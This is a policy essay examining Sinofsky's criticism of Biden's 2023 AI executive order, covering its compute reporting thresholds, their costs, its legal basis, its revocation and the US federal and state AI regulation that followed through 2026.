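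They had doubts too. They feared that the reports might lead to licensing, and that burdensome reports could divide the industry in two, with some developers staying just under the threshold to avoid them.

The 2024 proposal gives the best idea of how burdensome the reports would have been. On 26 January 2024, the bureau had sent a mandatory survey to the companies it identified, and it now proposed a permanent system. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any new large cluster, that it planned for the next six months. The company would have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. A company that stopped such work would have to keep confirming this for seven quarters.

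The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or a sixth of one employee's year. The training itself would cost vastly more. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, could do about 10^15 operations per second in theory. At 40 per cent of that speed, a run at the threshold needs

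10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 69 million hours on a single chip. At $2 an hour this comes to roughly $140 million. Even if each hour of paperwork cost $200, the company's annual bill of about $67,000 would be a twentieth of one per cent of the cost of a single run. The government may have underestimated the hours, but at ten times the estimate the share is still only half a per cent. Building a cluster at the reporting threshold would take about 100,000 of these chips, which cost more than $2 billion. No small company was going to cross either line by accident.

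Sinofsky quoted the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, 10^23 operations, but missed that it could apply to small developers. By the same arithmetic, that much computing cost about $140,000, which a start-up or a university laboratory could afford. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, announced a protein model that had taken about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold. The 2024 proposal left such models to a separate survey and defined "company" broadly enough to include universities. If the order's thresholds burdened small developers anywhere, they did so in biology, but the incumbents that Sinofsky had in mind were not selling protein models.

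The proposal also partly supported his argument about how reporting rules grow. It required the bureau's questions to address the subjects in the order but stated that they "may not be limited to" those subjects, and it added a category for any other information about safety or national security.

The bureau never had the chance to use that power. The proposal was not yet final in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Two months later Trump revoked the order behind the proposal, and there is no sign that the bureau completed the rule.

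### The thresholds since 2023

According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model that outsiders could identify as exceeding 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the same month, was below the threshold at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25. The order covered planned training as well as finished models, so xAI would probably have had to report its work before Trump took office. Elon Musk had announced xAI only in July 2023, so the first company known to have exceeded the threshold was a newcomer, though an extremely rich one.

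In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed the order's threshold by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. The European Union set its own threshold at 10^25, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had already identified 33 models above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions advice to raise the European figure to 10^26 and review it periodically, and points out that no government has an independent technical way to check the computation that a company reports.

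Meanwhile, strong models appeared far below the line. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to American models only months older, as Epoch AI (2026) recalled in a review of the year. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for the model underneath R1, which gives

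6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The threshold was about 30 times higher, so an American company could have trained the same model without reporting it. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that such gains in efficiency could make fixed thresholds less and less relevant to what regulators care about.

R1 also did well because it worked through problems at length before answering, and the order did not count that computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds the same gap in every existing threshold. It suggests that a model trained with only 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 if it does much more computation on each question. Developers can also stay under a threshold by adapting a smaller model or reusing parts of an old one.

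This is close to what Sinofsky predicted when he wrote that engineers would find another direction, but the motive was different. DeepSeek was never subject to the order, and American companies had many reasons to want cheaper training and better answers. Narayanan and colleagues expected this in 2023, when they wrote that the savings from efficiency were a much stronger incentive than avoiding the reporting requirement.

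State legislators still adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. California's governor signed *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and its main requirements took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of models above the threshold to publish safety information. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, the count includes later fine-tuning and other changes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. New York's RAISE Act used the same figure, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows, and at first applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing. In March 2026 the state amended it to follow California's law more closely, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

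In the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, California's lawmakers also addressed the worry about small companies more directly than Biden had. They reserved the heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenues, including those of affiliates, exceed $500 million, so a small company with one very large model has fewer duties than Google. They also told the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions and look for simpler ones that outsiders can verify. The department can only make recommendations, so the 10^26 threshold will remain in the law until the legislature changes it.

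## Was an executive order the wrong instrument, and what came after it?

Sinofsky objected to Biden's use of an executive order, whatever the merits of its timing and thresholds. He asked whether AI was such an immediate danger that the president had to "circumvent the democratic process". He argued that executive orders cover what a president already has the power to regulate, which may not be what needs regulating. They are also hard to challenge on their merits, and the officials who write them don't have to debate them in public or show who influenced them.

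The visa provisions were Sinofsky's best example of the first problem, because Biden could not reform immigration as a whole. He saw the same problem in the weapons provisions. Decades of law on chemical, biological and nuclear threats had given agencies so much authority that he thought even Congress would struggle to undo it. He was right that existing law shaped the order, but a president is supposed to stay within existing law, so his complaint is about Congress, which had not provided anything better.

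Sinofsky also compared the order unfavourably with the work of Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. But Franklin Roosevelt created that office in 1941 by executive order.

### Challenging an order in court

Sinofsky says opponents of an executive order can't contest its contents or their constitutionality, only whether the president exceeded the authority granted in "perhaps some hardly connected law". This is partly right. An argument about authority completely defeated an executive order in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither the Constitution nor any law gave him the power.

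Courts also judge what an order contains. In May 2025 a federal judge struck down Trump's order against the law firm Perkins Coie, partly because it violated the First Amendment by punishing the firm for its clients and views. Judges won't strike down an executive order or an Act of Congress merely because it is unwise.

Sinofsky could have based a stronger case on the Defense Production Act, the law behind the reporting requirement. Congress exempted actions under that law from the provision people normally use to sue federal agencies, so a developer who objected would have had to show that Biden had no power to impose the requirement or that it was unconstitutional. Most of the order's other instructions would have been even harder to contest, because telling an agency to write a report doesn't injure anyone in a way that would let them sue.

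Sinofsky was wrong to say that the order's definition of AI had no record of debate behind it, because the definition came from an Act of Congress. His better point was that a loose definition does little harm in a spending law.

The strongest objection is the lack of public debate. A Commerce Department agency had collected more than 1,400 public comments on AI accountability earlier in 2023, but the White House never put a draft of the order out for comment. That is one reason outsiders could not say where the computing thresholds came from. The government later consulted the public on open models and then on the draft reporting rule. The Defense Production Act requires at least 30 days of public comment on any regulation made under it, so the government could not have created the permanent reporting system without a comment period.

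### The testimony of March 2024

Lawyers and policy analysts developed the argument about presidential power in more detail. Neil Chilson (2024) gave the fullest version in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a House subcommittee on 21 March 2024. Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, was head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies. He cited Sinofsky's essay for the point that the order's definition of AI would cover financial software from the 1980s.

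Chilson found that the order was the third longest in American history and 88 times the length of the median order. Only Truman's manual for courts-martial and Jimmy Carter's update of it were longer. But his main target was section 4.2, which contained the reporting requirement. He gave three reasons why the Defense Production Act could not support it:

- The Act exists to increase production for national defence, and Biden was using it to demand confidential information from companies that might have no government contract.
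- The Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, which was considering 78 AI bills at the time. A president can't take over the decision because Congress is being slow.
- The Act is an emergency power, and Biden had not identified an emergency or said when it would end.

The argument about emergencies is the weakest. Section 705 of the Act, which Chilson thought was the most likely basis for the reports, lets the president collect information to study whether American industry can support national defence. It doesn't require him to declare an emergency, and the Commerce Department had used it for industry surveys for decades. Questions about who owns large computing clusters fit that purpose fairly well, but indefinite reports on how a commercial model performed in safety tests are harder to justify. No court ruled on the matter.

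Chilson's most useful contribution was to explain how advice to agencies can turn into duties for companies, which Sinofsky had asserted without explaining. This can happen under existing law. If a company promises to follow the government's safety guidelines and doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission can accuse it of deception. The commission also cites established best practices when it decides whether a company's conduct was unfair, and a court hearing a negligence claim could treat the guidelines as the standard of care.

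At the same hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head". He cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general who made the same complaint. Thierer wanted Congress to write a national framework that relied on existing agencies and overrode conflicting state laws. He was less hostile than Sinofsky to some of the order, calling its immigration measures sensible in an appendix to his testimony.

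Thierer acknowledged that some people had praised the order as a logical response to inaction in Congress. Sinofsky took the same inaction as a sign that Congress did not agree the matter was urgent. Deadlock could equally explain it, and Thierer doubted that Congress could pass any AI policy in an election year. In either case, inaction by Congress does not give a president new powers. In an influential opinion in the steel case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's authority is strongest when Congress has approved an action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has been silent.

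The defenders' better argument is that most of the order needed nothing new from Congress. Chilson conceded that many of its instructions were within the president's authority, and that this authority was strongest in managing the government's own use of AI. He counted 136 deliverables, of which 11 (about 8 per cent) were proposed regulations. The objection about presidential power is therefore strong against the reporting requirement but fairly weak against most of the rest of the order.

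### The revocation

Sinofsky predicted that the order would not last. Trump had reversed Obama's orders and Biden had reversed Trump's, which Sinofsky compared to building a product under "a constant threat of a reorg". On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked the order after 448 days, along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda.

Sinofsky was right about the reversal, but it did little of the damage he expected. Almost nobody had built anything around the reporting system, because the Commerce Department had not finished the permanent rule. The agencies had also done most of their work, and in October 2024 the White House announced that they had completed more than 100 actions on schedule.

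His objections are also in tension with each other. If it was too early to know what rules AI needed, an executive order had an advantage over a law, because the next president could cancel it in a day, while a mistaken law could have lasted for decades. Companies do need stable rules for long-term investments, but that is a reason to legislate once people understand the problem, and Sinofsky thought they did not yet understand it.

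On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or change whatever conflicted with the new policy of maintaining American dominance in AI. He also called for an action plan within 180 days. Trump took his definition of AI from the same 2020 law that Biden had used, and it is broad enough to include the 1981 spreadsheet.

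The reporting requirement and Biden's White House AI Council ended, but much of the administrative work survived under other names. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on government AI but kept the chief AI officers and a set of minimum practices for high-impact uses, including testing and human oversight. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute just after the order was issued, to test advanced models. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it continued to test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

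California and New York had adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it remained in state law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He could not cancel those laws himself, since an executive order doesn't override a state statute.

There is no known evidence that Sinofsky's essay influenced the revocation. In December 2023, Trump had promised to cancel the order, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Sinofsky made only the first complaint. Chilson's footnote shows that the essay reached a congressional hearing, but not that it changed anyone's mind. Sriram Krishnan, until then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a White House adviser on AI, but his appointment links the White House to the firm, not to the essay.

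### Federal action on AI models in 2026

Trump revoked Biden's order, but the White House was involved in AI development again by spring 2026, when it intervened informally with Anthropic. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had alarmed officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then took an "outsized" role in AI policy, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare.

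The administration then drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity. Most of it dealt with the government's own defences, including better protection for federal networks and a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Developers could also ask whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model" and voluntarily give the government and selected partners access before release. The National Security Agency would lead the classified tests used to decide which models were covered. The drafters added a sentence ruling out any mandatory licence.

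Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks told him that people in the industry worried voluntary review would become a licensing system and help China. Sinofsky had feared a similar expansion of regulation in 2023. Other Trump supporters wanted more regulation, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had just asked for mandatory testing.

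Frazier and Rozenshtein considered the draft about as mild as a serious response could be. They argued that abandoning it would not keep the government out of AI, because officials would still get access to models through private arrangements "with no stable rules at all". They also thought a government without a settled process would overreact in a crisis. Like Sinofsky, they wanted Congress to provide stability, but they didn't think it should wait.

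Trump issued a version of the order on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, with voluntary sharing of models before release. More than four months later, the administration had still not published the framework for carrying it out. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could also share them with foreign governments. The paper's full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which Sacks had warned about.

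On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, issuing an export-control directive that led Anthropic to disable two of its models until early July. After abrupt export-control moves on both Anthropic and OpenAI, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, Stan (2026) reported on 9 July in *Brad Smith*. Smith did not oppose regulation as such, and in October he called for global rules, as Revell reported.

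The table compares these measures with Biden's order.

| Measure | Legal basis | Effect on developers | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Defense Production Act for the reports, existing agency powers for most other tasks | Had to report large training runs and test results, but needed no approval | Public text, and a draft rule open to comment in 2024 |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | The president's authority over federal agencies | Could choose to share models before release | Public text, but framework still unpublished in October |
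| Commerce directive, June 2026 | Export-control law | Anthropic disabled two models until early July | No transparent rules, according to Smith |

By Sinofsky's standards, the Commerce directive was worse than the order he attacked. Biden's reporting requirement never took a model out of use, while the directive left Anthropic with two products offline. Export-control law exists to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, and using it to govern AI models is a clear case of regulating whatever existing law lets the government control. Companies would also find the directive hard to challenge, because Congress has exempted most decisions under the main export-control law from ordinary lawsuits against agencies, much as it did with the Defense Production Act. Anthropic could still have argued that the department exceeded its powers, but with its products offline it had a strong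 reason to negotiate instead.

Trump's order imposed no duties, so it is harder to criticize on that ground than Biden's. Its weakness is that the framework is secret. In October 2026 outsiders could not tell which models it covered, whereas a developer could read Biden's thresholds and work out whether they applied.

### Congress and Sinofsky's new essays

Three years after Sinofsky told the alarmists to take their case to Congress, it had major proposals before it but had passed no law on the most advanced models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

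- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

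All three go further than Biden's order by allowing a model to be blocked, a power the order gave to nobody. If one of them passed, it would answer Sinofsky's objection about democratic process, but he would probably dislike everything else about it.

The legislative process is also not always as open as Sinofsky suggested. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Large companies can therefore offer legislators their own text in private, as Sinofsky suspected they had done with the White House. But members of Congress must eventually debate and vote on a bill in public.

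Sinofsky wrote about government intervention again on 23 July 2026, in *Distillation Is Not Anti-American, Weaponizing It Is*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. In April the White House had issued a memorandum warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities to distil American models, and a House committee had advanced a bill on the subject, according to Sokhansanj's commentary for Lawfare. Bessent suggested sanctions on foreign companies that distilled American models unlawfully, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

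In his summary of the essay, Sinofsky calls recent attempts at government intervention "short-sighted" and based on "technically weak arguments". Others had similar doubts. Sokhansanj wanted policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before restricting models. American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, pointed out that companies across the industry use distillation to improve their own models, so a broad restriction could hurt American developers.

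On 29 September Sinofsky published *Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…*. He describes it as about the US government's history of controlling technology, "coupled with abuse of that technology", with encryption as an example. Mark Neely, a technology adviser in Sydney, read it in *AI regulation* (2026) as a parable for AI, in which officials repeatedly tried to control encryption and then abused the controls. Sinofsky had raised this theme in 2023, when he complained that the government used face recognition on innocent people while discouraging companies from developing it. He wrote that giving the government ready access to AI was "almost worse" than giving it to the private sector, because the government could abuse people's data far more than any company.
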